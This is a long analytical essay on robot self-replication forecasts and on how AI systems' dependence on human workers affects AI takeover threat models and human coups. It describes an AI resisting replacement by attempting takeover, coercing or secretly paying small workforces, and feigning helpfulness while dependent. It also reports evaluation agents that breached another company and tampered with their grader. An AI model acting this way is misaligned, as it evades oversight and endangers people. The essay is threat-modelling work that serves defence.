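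Morgan Stanley expects about a billion humanoid robots by 2050. The curve that Zaccone and colleagues fitted to this forecast reaches 626,000 in 2030, 13 million in 2035 and 137 million in 2040. To match the curve, the number of humanoids would have to grow about 2.3-fold a year on average until 2030, so shipments over the next two or three years will show whether the forecast is roughly right.

### Robots that build robots

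Production could grow much faster if robots made more robots. Davidson and Hadshar call the result an industrial explosion and describe three stages of it in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note from Forethought.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers. The note estimates that better instructions could double each worker's output, better-run organisations could triple it, and people leaving office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gains and rounding down gives about ten times today's physical output. This stage could begin soon after AI can do most office work, because it needs no new robots. The first two gains would let a sixth of the workers produce today's output.

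In the second stage, robots gradually replace these workers, until factories, mines and machines can together make more factories, mines and machines, though no single robot has to copy itself. In the third stage, very small machines (nanotechnology) do the building, because small things can generally reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think machines could eventually double in days or weeks. Animals show that such speeds are physically possible, but they are weak evidence that engineers will match them.

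The second stage matters most for how long people remain necessary, and Forethought estimates its initial speed in two ways:

- US manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value in 2022. At that rate, they would take about two years to produce as much capital as they already have. AI management might make them two to four times as productive, which would bring the time down to a year or less.
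- A robot that worked day and night, twice as productively as an average labourer, would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for a copy of itself in five months. Building new factories, and building them in a hurry, would raise the cost enough to stretch this to one or two years, and cheap AI labour might bring it back to about one.

Both calculations assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies, so the year starts only once it can. They are also rough, and at one point the note gives the initial doubling time as "a few years".

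The doublings would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect, based on other industries, that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. If it took three, then three doublings would take a year each, the next three would take six months each, and the three after that would take three months each. The stock would grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years.

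### Construction time and materials

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which also expects an industrial explosion, gives a lead time of one to three years for power stations and high-tech factories, excluding permits. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in ten months. In the paper's example, automated factories could reproduce themselves in two years at full capacity, but they devote only three-quarters of their capacity to this, so their number doubles about every two and a half years.

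Going from 10,000 humanoids to 100 million takes a little over 13 doublings, or about 13 years at one doubling a year and 33 years at one every two and a half years. But robot makers could get through many of those doublings without building factories from scratch. According to the same paper, a car is about ten times as heavy as a humanoid, so a car industry that makes about 100 million vehicles a year handles as much material as a billion humanoids would need. Carmakers that switched to robots would still need far more chips, motors and batteries than their suppliers make now. Construction time is therefore a stronger objection for fabs and power stations than for robot assembly plants.

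Materials could also limit growth. The paper considers a hundredfold increase in the world's energy use, supplied by solar panels covering an area equal to 2% of the oceans. The panels would need about 20 billion tons of copper, but known and estimated deposits hold only about 6.6 billion. The paper notes that ordinary rock contains many thousands of times more copper at lower concentrations, and that better technology might use less. This is a good reason to doubt that copper shortages would soon stop growth, but they could still slow it, because poorer ore takes more energy and machinery to mine, and building robots would require both too. Copper would not seriously limit production of the first few million robots, which may be all an AI population needs to manage without people.

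Growth also needs financing. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models an economy in which workers' savings help finance the machines that replace them, so automation that cuts wages too quickly can run short of money. Automation escapes this limit once the income from machines pays for further machines. The model does not predict when that would happen, and a government or rich company could finance the gap if it wanted the robots badly enough.

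### When robots could replace themselves

Zaccone and colleagues work out when a robot population would keep growing through its own work. The condition depends on a number they call P:

P(a) = (r_A / δ_A) × exp(K_R × a)

Here *a* is the number of working humanoids in billions, *r_A* is how many new robots each existing one contributes in a year, and *δ_A* is the share that retire each year. *K_R* is positive if robots become more productive as their numbers grow and negative if they become less so. Robots produce more new robots than retire when P is above 1, but their numbers fall when it is below 1 unless people keep making more.

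The table applies the formula to invented values. A retirement rate of 0.20 means that robots last five years on average.

| New robots per robot a year | Retirement rate | K_R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 | P = 0.75, so the population shrinks |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | P = 1.5, so it doubles about every seven years |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | P = 1.5, so it doubles about every 14 years |
| 0.15 | 0.20 | +0.1 | It shrinks below about 2.9 billion robots and grows above that |
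| 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.1 | It grows until it reaches about 4.1 billion |

Doubling a robot's working life, as in the third row, raises P exactly as much as doubling its output. When Zaccone and colleagues varied their assumptions over wide ranges, working life had the strongest influence on how productive robots would need to be to outnumber people by 2100. Lee's worry about repairs is therefore central, though repairs get much less attention than robot hands.

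Passing the threshold would not by itself cause explosive growth. If robots work for five years, doubling their population every year would require each one to contribute about 0.89 new robots a year, three times the figure in the second row.

Nobody has measured *r_A* or *K_R*, and Zaccone and colleagues fitted to data only the part of their model that describes the growth of ordinary manufacturing organised by people. That part alone gives about 4 billion humanoids in 2100, well short of the human population. The threshold is useful for working out what to measure, not as a forecast. Zaccone and colleagues recommend tracking how many robots factories make and owners retire, the hours robots work, the resources they use, and the share of robot-making work that robots do.

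A single number for robot production also combines mining, chips, power and assembly. If robots did nearly all the assembly but people still ran the fabs, an analyst could easily credit the robots with production that would stop if the fab technicians left. A value above 1 would be good evidence of independence from people only if it covered every part of the chain.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee differ widely on when AI might become self-sufficient, meaning able to keep expanding with no people alive. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, by about 2036. Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance that it happens within 20 years below 10%, and the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

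One reason for the gap is that Cotra thinks software is the main thing keeping humanoids from being very useful. If she is right, better AI would make existing hardware much more useful and give companies a reason to build many more robots. She expects robots to learn many physical tasks at once from broad training, as language models learned to write, code and answer questions. Companies are also trying to automate software and physical work at the same time, so she doesn't expect either to be delayed until the other is done.

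Lee thinks robot bodies are far from good enough, and that physical products spread slowly even when they work. Six years before the conversation, he watched Starship's delivery robots, which are simple boxes on wheels, bring lunch to students. He thought they would soon be everywhere, but they still aren't. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Lee also expects specialised robots, each with a person nearby to load and repair it, to stay cheaper than humanoids for most work.

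Lee allows 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid with all the important human abilities to between 100 million and a billion affordable ones. That means roughly doubling today's numbers every year, which is not especially slow. His median of 50 years therefore implies that it will take 30 years or more to build the first good enough humanoid or to automate the last jobs it can't do. Cotra thinks millions of robots could be enough for an AI population of reasonable size, and the curve based on Morgan Stanley's forecast reaches 13 million in 2035 without any help from robots. The disagreement therefore depends less on the number of robots than on what each one can do and how long it lasts.

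Results since the summer favour Cotra on what robots can do. General-purpose language models quickly got better at controlling existing robots, as she would expect if software were the main obstacle. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes one painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with a cheap robot arm after five tries. Lee now sees robotics following the path of language models. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) compares a Google robot model from July 2023 to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that came about five years before capable coding agents. If robots took the same time, comparably useful ones would arrive around 2028. But there is still no comparable evidence that robots can work for years at a reasonable repair cost, and much of Lee's case rests on durability and repair costs. A date in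 the 2030s now looks more plausible than it did when the two spoke, and Lee's estimate of a less than 10% chance within 20 years looks too low.

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what would change their minds. Cotra would watch how quickly robot hands improve, how many humanoids factories make and how well robots handle small surprises. She would move her date later if general-purpose robotics stagnated. Lee would look at how many robots there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easy they are to repair. He would conclude that he was wrong if the number of humanoids rose rapidly, even if they were mediocre.

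Cotra and Lee would disagree about a fab that cut its staff by using specialised machines. Cotra would count it as progress towards self-sufficiency, because any automation reduces the number of people AI systems need. Lee would expect the cuts to stop at 95% or 99%, with people still doing the remaining work. If robotics advanced quickly but companies bought few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people will remain essential. A chipmaker such as Samsung, which aims for autonomous factories by 2030, could provide a test by publishing how many hours people still work per wafer and on which tasks.

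Cotra also sees a route that needs few humanoid robots. Highly capable AI systems might direct people and robots in biology laboratories to create tiny, partly biological machines that reproduce themselves. Lee accepts that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some such technology, but thinks it could take decades. Cotra doesn't think anyone can confidently call this route very unlikely. Humanoid sales and tests of robot hands would give little warning of it.

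## What dependence on people implies for AI takeover

AI systems will probably need human workers for at least a few more years, even if Cotra is right about how fast robots will improve. Until machines can do all the work, an AI system that wiped out humanity would probably destroy itself too. This dependence is a weaker deterrent to takeover, because people can go on working for a system that rules them.

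### Three premises

AI Impacts made the argument in reply to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts was discussing only extinction. Extended to every kind of takeover, the argument has three premises:

1. AI systems need human work to keep running.
2. A takeover would end that work.
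3. An AI system able to take over would know this and would want to survive.

AI systems need human work today, but an AI system that lost its human workers would survive if it could replace them before its stocks ran out. Electricity would be the most urgent problem, because the grid would fail long before most chips did. If the system could keep even a few power stations running, it might have years to learn the other jobs instead of about a day.

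The claim that a takeover would end human work is the weakest of the three. AI Impacts considers whether an AI system could enslave or persuade the workers it needs, and replies that getting all of them to cooperate would be much harder than winning over a small, selected group. That reply would be strong if each worker had to share the system's aims, but the linemen at Spruce Pine restored the power because it was their job, and they didn't need to approve of what the chips would do. If an AI system gained control of their employer or government, most workers might keep working as long as they were paid. AI Impacts' reply is more convincing if the workers know what has happened and can refuse together.

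It is harder to judge whether an AI system would know and care that it depends on people. Some AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, have been bad at keeping themselves going. According to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, Andon Labs, a startup that puts agents in charge of small businesses, found that its earlier vending-machine agents kept buying things because they did not understand how close they were to bankruptcy. A system able to take over the world would presumably plan much better. The premise that a system would know and care about its dependence is least reliable for one that can do great damage but cannot foresee all the consequences.

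A system that understood the danger might still attempt a takeover. Suppose an AI system expects its developers to replace it within a year, leaving it a 2% chance of achieving its goals if it does nothing. A takeover attempt that raised that chance to 10% would look worthwhile, even though it would probably end in the system's destruction. AI Impacts also acknowledges that a system without long-term goals might not care whether it survived, but points out that such a system would have less reason to seek power.

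AI systems can do harm without seeking power, though. During an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reports that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. These agents were nowhere near taking over the world, but an agent trying to get a better score has no obvious reason to consider who will maintain the power grid.

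### AI agents that hire people

An AI system that could pay people would not have to force them to work. A few AI agents already hire people for physical jobs. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and handed the space to an agent called Luna. According to blooloop, Luna posted job listings, interviewed applicants by phone and decided whom to hire. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes human attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves while Luna handles inventory, prices and suppliers.

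Luna also monitors its staff and makes odd mistakes. PYMNTS reports that it tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan while using a contractor website's country menu. The shop's two full-time workers are legally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay (Fortune, 2026). If Luna gave them a dangerous order, they could complain to a human employer.

Most other known cases involve RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026 where AI agents can hire strangers. Semafor reported that one agent helping to run a convention noticed the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) describes the tasks as small and sometimes strange, such as checking that a shop's address exists, and says the agents usually work for a company or developer.

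Many more people have offered to work for AI agents than agents have hired. RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of its launch and more than 776,000 by July. By December it advertised just over 787,000 profiles, so sign-ups seem to have nearly stopped. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 listings in February and found that 99 had come through software connections instead of the ordinary website, though some of those may have come from people using scripts. Only 37 of the 303 were marked as completed, and 35 of these showed no worker.

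A later count also suggests that few agents are hiring. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 779 task listings collected on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Almost half required physical-world action, but only 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or a bot, and those came from 20 account names. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of the 779.

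The site may label some AI agents as human. In February it labelled 300 of the 303 requesters as human, including every one that had used a software connection. Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that workers cannot reliably tell whether they are working for a person or an AI system, and see only their own task, not its purpose. So an AI system might be able to get physical work done without the workers knowing they worked for it.

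*The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a 2026 legal paper, argues that an agent gains all the physical abilities of the people it hires, such as driving and moving objects. This is true for simple tasks, but a stranger hired for $25, the median price in February, cannot repair an etching chamber. Nearly everyone who can do that repair already works for a chipmaker or one of its suppliers. An AI system that needed these workers would gain more from managing their employer, as Luna manages a shop, than from posting advertisements.

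### From millions of workers to a few thousand

Suppose AI systems needed 30 million people. If each earned $50,000 a year, their wages would total $1.5 trillion a year, and other people would have to keep farms, hospitals and governments running for them. The AI systems would therefore have to rule over something like today's economy. They couldn't keep their control secret with so many people involved, and they would need most of those people to accept the arrangement or see no alternative.

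If the number of people the system needs fell to 3,000, paying each of them $200,000 a year would cost $600 million, which a large company could afford. At that size, as Cotra told Lee, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" becomes a serious part of takeover scenarios. AI Impacts' reply would also no longer hold, because getting a small group to cooperate was the easy case in its comparison.

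Rare skills would make recruitment harder. If only 30,000 people in the world could do the work, an AI system that needed 3,000 of them would have to win over or coerce one in ten. If the system could guide unskilled workers through the same jobs, its recruits could be almost anyone, which is one reason AI-directed labour matters to the threat of takeover as well as to industry.

A smaller workforce is also less likely to reveal a secret. Suppose each worker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of alerting outsiders in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so within a year is 95% with 3,000 workers and 26% with 300. These chances would be lower if the workers had seen a colleague punished for talking.

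But a small workforce is easier for outsiders to watch. With 3,000 workers, though not with 30 million, a government could regularly speak to each one in private, find out whether anyone was threatening their families, and notice if several of them suddenly moved. Officials would have to know who the workers were, and an AI system could watch the same people. A workforce of intermediate size, perhaps a few hundred thousand, might be too large to interview but still small enough for one company or government to control.

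### RAND's study of extinction

In May 2025 RAND, a US research organisation, published a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team then tried to disprove this by considering nuclear war, disease and climate change.

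Vermeer's team concluded that nuclear weapons would probably leave survivors even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. It could not rule out extinction through disease or extreme warming, but thought either would be immensely difficult to bring about, partly because people are so numerous and widely scattered. It found that an AI system would need four things in any of these scenarios:

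- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The Sociable also lists these conditions. The last is similar to the reassuring argument but has a different basis. AI Impacts expects an AI system to keep people alive for the sake of its own survival. RAND reasons that some people would survive the first disaster, so the system would have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse. This fills a gap in the reassuring argument, because even a system without the goal of surviving would fail if the power went off before it had finished. But the system would have to last only until it finished, so it could meet RAND's condition without being able to make new chips.

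The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about such risks, replied that an AI system could take control before causing extinction. The system could then use human help and take as long as it liked, since people would probably never regain control. This is compatible with RAND's finding that extinction requires machines that can run without people, but the two differ about the order of events. The Observatory's order is more plausible for a system that plans ahead, because it could keep its human workers until it had replaced them.

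The RAND study by Vermeer et al. examines only whether AI could kill every person, not takeover itself. It deliberately excludes lesser catastrophes, including the collapse of society. A reckless takeover attempt that failed for lack of maintenance workers could still kill a great many people.

### When people choose which AI systems to restore

Dependence on people might also make AI systems helpful, even if no AI system plans ahead. Lo and Zhao, at MIT, model this as natural selection. They call a group of AI copies that share software and infrastructure a lineage. In each cycle of training and deployment, a failure has a small chance *p* of affecting every copy in the lineage at once. Helping people takes up a fraction *c* of a copy's resources, so copies that help multiply more slowly in normal times.

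After a failure, people restore some of the copies. They restore a helpful copy with probability *s* and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how accurately they choose. The lineage may also be able to restore itself, and *h* is its capacity to do so as a fraction of people's capacity. If people offer no rewards apart from restoration, selection favours a lineage in which this share of actions is helpful:

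f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)h/(2s − 1)

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The term p/c is the value of helping people as insurance against failures. Restoring unhelpful copies by mistake reduces that value, and so does any ability the lineage has to restore itself. The table shows the results if failures happen in 2% of cycles and helping uses 10% of resources.

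| How often people choose correctly (*s*) | AI's own capacity compared with people's (*h*) | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 100% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0% |

In the model, selection favours no helpful behaviour if AI is too autonomous or people's choices are too inaccurate. Once *h* reaches p/((1 − p)c), even perfect choices by people make no difference. With the table's values, this happens when AI can do only about a fifth as much restoring as people can. Even if AI cannot restore itself, people's accuracy, *s*, has to be above ((1 − p)c + p)/((1 − p)c + 2p), or about 86%, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

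People could do better by also rewarding helpful AI systems in normal times, for example with computing power or data. If the extra reward fully makes up for what a system loses by helping, selection favours lineages that always help.

The people who physically restore AI systems today could hardly reach 86% accuracy in choosing which ones to restore. Linemen who reconnect a data centre restore every AI system inside it, without knowing which ones have treated people well. Developers and data-centre owners can choose which systems to restart, so any accurate choosing depends on them. Lo and Zhao also find that selection can work against careful choosing, because those who evaluate AI systems bear the burden while everyone shares the benefit.

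Dependence on people can also shrink in the model. AI lineages may invest in repairing themselves, and selection favors this over helping people once it gives more protection for the same resources. Even if AI technology doesn't improve, the AI population can grow until a fixed amount of human help is spread too thinly to matter.

In the model, an AI population that cannot restore itself at all cannot drive the human population to zero. If the human population declined, people would restore fewer AI systems after each failure, so the AI population would shrink and do less harm. This supports the first part of the reassuring argument without assuming that AI systems care about survival. But the guarantee is weak, because the human population might fluctuate or stay small instead of recovering.

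When AI can restore itself, chance may determine whether people survive. One set of 1,000 simulations all began from the same starting point. In 52% of them, AI systems became helpful enough within ten human generations for lasting human population growth. In the rest, people could die out while the AI population kept growing.

Selection in the model is also very slow. In three of Lo and Zhao's examples, AI populations took 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years, to come close to the behaviour that selection favoured, whereas Cotra expects self-sufficient AI within about ten years. Nobody has measured the model's main quantities, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

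The model also leaves out planning by AI systems, and it defines an aligned system by what it does, whatever its goals. A system that planned for its own future could notice that people restore helpful systems, help people for as long as it needed them, and stop once it could manage without them. Until then, it would behave just like a system that wanted to help. Good behaviour from an AI system that depends on people is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave once it no longer needs them.

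### What to change in a threat model

An analyst should estimate the date of a possible takeover separately from the date when AI could become self-sufficient. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI by 2031. Her estimate of the chance that AI has deliberately caused extinction by then should be at most about 10%, plus a little for the possibility that a system that isn't self-sufficient could last just long enough to kill everyone. Her estimate for takeover can be higher, because takeover depends on whether AI systems could gain control of the institutions people work for, which might happen before there are many capable robots.

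Takeover would then come first, followed by a period in which people kept working while machines replaced them, and only then, possibly, extinction. Cotra adds that AI systems could become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they need, perhaps in secret. She also expects a period in which people still do some jobs and nobody is sure whether machines could replace them. She therefore argues that developers should put safeguards in place before AI is obviously self-sufficient.

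Ordinary automation is a poor warning sign of an AI takeover. Running a fab or power station without people would be more suspicious if it reduced output, because the main benefit would be learning whether it could be done. Other signs might include stocks of spare chips and fuel far larger than a company could use, or skilled workers who take orders from an AI system and cannot name a person responsible for it. An investigator would still have to rule out innocent explanations, such as preparations for a pandemic.

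Testing whether an AI system is self-sufficient could itself be dangerous. AI Impacts warns against asking an AI system to show that it can recreate itself, since this would give it the practice it needs. Counting the jobs that people still do would be safer.

The number of people AI systems need could also fall suddenly. RAND warns that a single software update might be enough to make millions of robots already in use serve a hostile AI system. Analysts should therefore track how many robots a single company can update remotely, as well as how many exist and what they can do now.

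If AI systems took over while they still needed people, there might still be time to respond afterwards. How much pressure workers could apply would depend on how long the AI systems could run without their work. Grid operators who stopped work could cut power to most data centres within days, but hospitals and water pumps would lose power too. Chip workers could stop work with less immediate harm to others, but an AI system with plenty of chips might not be affected for years. Both groups would need to know that a takeover had happened and be able to coordinate without systems that the AI controlled.

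*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) argues that governments should develop emergency plans for losing control of AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise about a robot insurgency in which participants prioritized fast analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed plan made in advance. Such a plan should name the people who can keep essential services running if AI systems have to be disconnected, because the AI systems may depend on some of the same workers.

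## What automation implies for seizures of power by people

Anyone who wants to seize a country also needs other people's work. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that even dictators have relied on soldiers to use force, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. AI systems that did these jobs and obeyed only a few people would remove the chance that somebody refuses, even if the systems never acted on goals of their own.

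Automation could help people seize power in several ways. A head of state could insist that military robots obey him even when his orders are illegal. The chief executive of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that an army later buys. A small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to hack into the army's robots or build robots of its own. Raising a private army now takes so many people that somebody would report it, but a fully automated weapons factory would have no workers to notice and report what it was making.

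The argument depends on future robots that can fully replace soldiers and future factories that can run without people. No army has such robots, and even the US Army's most ambitious plan for an automated shell plant includes about 70 workers.

### Refusing to shoot and refusing to work

Soldiers can resist a seizure of power by refusing to shoot, and workers can do so by stopping supplies. When soldiers refuse, it matters within hours, because plotters have no force behind them if their troops won't arrest the government. A refusal by workers takes longer to have an effect, because a new ruler can use existing stocks until they run out.

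A coup can succeed with the support of only a tenth of the army. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won, for example by capturing a radio station and announcing that the generals support them. This can work even if most of the other soldiers dislike the new ruler, because nobody knows what the others think and it is dangerous to ask.

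The same reasoning applies to robots. Davidson gives the example of an army in which 10% of the machines are secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% do nothing during a constitutional crisis, so the plotter would win. Building military robots to stop when they cannot determine whether an order is legal would not prevent this kind of coup.

### Berlin in 1920 and Myanmar in 2021

In March 1920, several thousand right-wing paramilitaries marched into Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, an official who opposed the new German republic, chancellor. Most of the army did nothing, and its commanders refused to fire on the paramilitaries, so the elected government fled. The soldiers' refusal to shoot had helped the coup, but workers defeated it with a general strike that stopped the trains and cut off most of Berlin's gas, water and electricity. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central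 bank refused to give him money. He gave up after about four days.

A mass strike failed to dislodge the generals in Myanmar, where the army arrested the country's elected leaders on 1 February 2021. Doctors, teachers, railway workers and bank staff walked out, and hospitals, trains and banks were soon barely working. But most soldiers kept obeying their commanders. The army killed hundreds of protesters within months, and the country slid into civil war.

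Kapp had few troops and needed the ministries, railways and banks to work for him almost at once. The government he had driven out was still issuing orders from another city, so officials could obey it instead. Myanmar's generals controlled the whole army and had locked up their rivals. They also had income from natural gas exports, which the strikers could not easily stop, so they could hold out longer than striking nurses and bank clerks could go without wages.

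Two cases can't establish a rule, but these suggest that workers have a good chance against a ruler whose soldiers are few or undecided and a poor chance against an army that will shoot. If so, automating soldiers would strengthen a ruler against workers even before the rest of the economy was automated. A ruler with a few thousand obedient robots could be in the same position as Myanmar's generals, with a force that would fire on strikers when ordered, while still needing millions of people to run farms and power stations.

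Robot soldiers would need mechanics, and Ukraine's experience with ground robots suggests they would need many. But a coup can be over in days, so mechanics couldn't stop one by refusing to work if the robots could run for two weeks without them. They would have more influence over whether the new ruler stayed in power. A careful plotter would choose mechanics for their loyalty, which is easier with a few hundred people than with an army.

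### Coal, oil and the power to cut off energy

Workers' ability to stop supplies may also have helped to create modern democracy. According to *Carbon democracy* (Mitchell, 2009), industrial countries in the late 19th century came to depend on coal from a few regions, which reached users through a small number of railways, canals and ports. Miners, railwaymen and dockers at the junctions could cut off factories, homes and power stations, which gave them positional power on a national scale.

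Miners were also unusually independent. They typically worked in pairs, out of sight of any supervisor, and decided for themselves where to cut and how much rock to leave holding up the roof. Many of their strikes were to defend this independence. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average for workers in major industries.

A wave of strikes in 1889 shocked Kaiser Wilhelm II into dropping Bismarck's hard-line social policy and supporting labour reforms. The following year, 260,000 people stopped work in the coalfields of England and Wales. By the 1920s, miners, dockers and railwaymen had formed alliances that could shut down much of a country's energy supply, though their strikes did not always succeed.

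Mitchell argues that oil weakened this power. Coal had needed the cooperation of millions of workers, according to *Carbon Democracy*, Energy Humanities' summary of his account. Producing the same energy from oil takes far fewer workers, and they work above ground where managers can see them. Pipelines do much of the work that railwaymen did, and a tanker can change course if the dockers at one port go on strike. The switch from coal to oil is a rough precedent for automation, since it let countries keep their energy supply while depending on fewer people.

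Some historians dispute parts of this. Peyman Jafari answers Mitchell in *Linkages of oil and politics* (2019) with the example of the Iranian revolution of 1978–79. The oil industry produced five to six million barrels a day with only about 2.3% of Iran's workers (81,000 people), or 4.5% (159,000) including subcontractors, according to Weekly Worker's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil*. *Reasons to Revolt* concludes that the oil workers' strikes paralysed the state and paved the way for the Shah's fall. Oil production needed fewer workers, but those workers could still stop it.

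How the oil workers used that power depended on politics. When a strike committee took over oil production, Jafari writes, it gave Ayatollah Khomeini's new revolutionary council the authority to act as a rival government. According to *Fluid History* (Jafari, 2018), Khomeini then gained control of the strikes, which let him determine how the revolution ended. Jafari's thesis recounts that oil workers' councils challenged the new state between 1979 and 1982, but the state repressed them and absorbed what was left. The workers' place in production can hardly have changed much in those few years. In 1978 they had been part of a mass movement against an unpopular ruler, but by 1982 they faced a government that had wide support and was at war.

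Coal did not always help democracy either. Victor Seow's *Carbon Technocracy* describes a huge coal mine in Manchuria that Japanese, Chinese Nationalist and Communist authorities ran in turn, none of them democratic.

Mitchell rejects the idea that a fuel determines a country's politics, so these cases weaken his argument less than they weaken simpler versions of it. Workers' place in production gives them an opportunity, but they still need organisation and allies to use it. Iran also shows the difference between needing few people and needing none. If machines had run the oilfields, the Shah would have faced the same crowds in the streets but would have kept his oil revenue.

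### Losing power without a coup

People could also lose power gradually without anyone planning it, through steps that might each seem sensible at the time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they can't run without people. As AI systems take over more of the work, companies need fewer employees and governments rely less on their citizens' taxes and cooperation. Each change makes the others harder to resist. For example, companies that no longer need many workers can use their wealth to lobby against laws that protect workers.

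*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI with oil. Governments funded by oil often neglect their citizens because they don't depend on them for revenue, which is part of what economists call the resource curse. Forethought makes the same comparison, with taxes on AI companies in place of oil money. Suppose a government gets 90% of its revenue from a few automated companies and 10% from everyone else. A general strike would then threaten only a tenth of its revenue, when it once would have threatened most of it.

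In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) extends the argument to armies. He argues that throughout history, the owners of capital have needed workers, and a country's military power has depended on its population. If AI and humanoid robots ended both kinds of dependence, elites would have reason to undo reforms such as public education and no reason to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs. Carvalho also thinks that industrial countries built welfare states to head off socialist revolution, a threat that would worry a government much less if robots guarded it. He presents this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

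Norway, the usual counterexample, has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It had strong institutions before it found the oil, and it saves much of the income in a public fund. Norway shows that a government with a large oil income doesn't have to neglect its citizens. But the Norwegian state still needs its people to staff its hospitals, pay taxes and serve in its army, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need its people at all.

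Votes are a better answer. Most retired people do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they turn out to vote. The many people who lost their jobs to machines could still vote too. But an election changes the government only if officials, judges and soldiers act on the result. An incumbent who had replaced them with machines that obeyed him could stay in office after losing.

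Ownership could help in a similar way. If most people held shares in automated companies, directly or through a public fund, they would have an income that didn't depend on their work. But governments have often seized property from landowners and foreign oil companies, and shareholders who could neither strike nor fight would depend on courts to protect them.

These objections show that the slow route is avoidable, and Norway's history suggests it would be easiest to avoid while the state still needs its people. Institutions that people set up during that time are more likely to last than ones they have to ask for afterwards.

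### Lindsay's case that people will matter more

Jon Lindsay, an international relations scholar and former US Navy intelligence officer, expects military AI to make people more important. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes judgment (deciding what matters and what is worth the risk) more valuable, much as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. War is full of unreliable information and hard moral choices, so armies will need more people who can exercise judgment, including junior soldiers who can tell when a system is wrong and repair it.

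If AI gets good at solving one problem, a clever enemy will change the problem, and people will have to notice the change. Lindsay (2024) argues in *The More Dismal Science* that easier prediction tends to make military institutions more complex. If he is right, someone plotting to seize power would need the cooperation of many skilled people, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plot.

Goldfarb and Lindsay concede two points that weaken this reassurance. They write that when people can specify judgments in advance, organisations have more reason to concentrate decisions at the top: "The commander commands, and the machines faithfully execute." They also expect full automation of many logistical and administrative tasks, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. Such tasks were the work of the clerks and suppliers whose refusal helped to defeat Kapp.

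A coup may also be easier to automate than a war. Guarding a broadcasting station or clearing a square is a fairly well-defined task, carried out in a city the plotters know, against people who are mostly unarmed. Machines too crude to beat a foreign army could still be good enough for that. An army may also need fewer people even as each one becomes more important, and a commander who relies on 200 specialists has fewer people to win over than one who relies on 20,000 soldiers.

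### What armed forces have fielded since 2023

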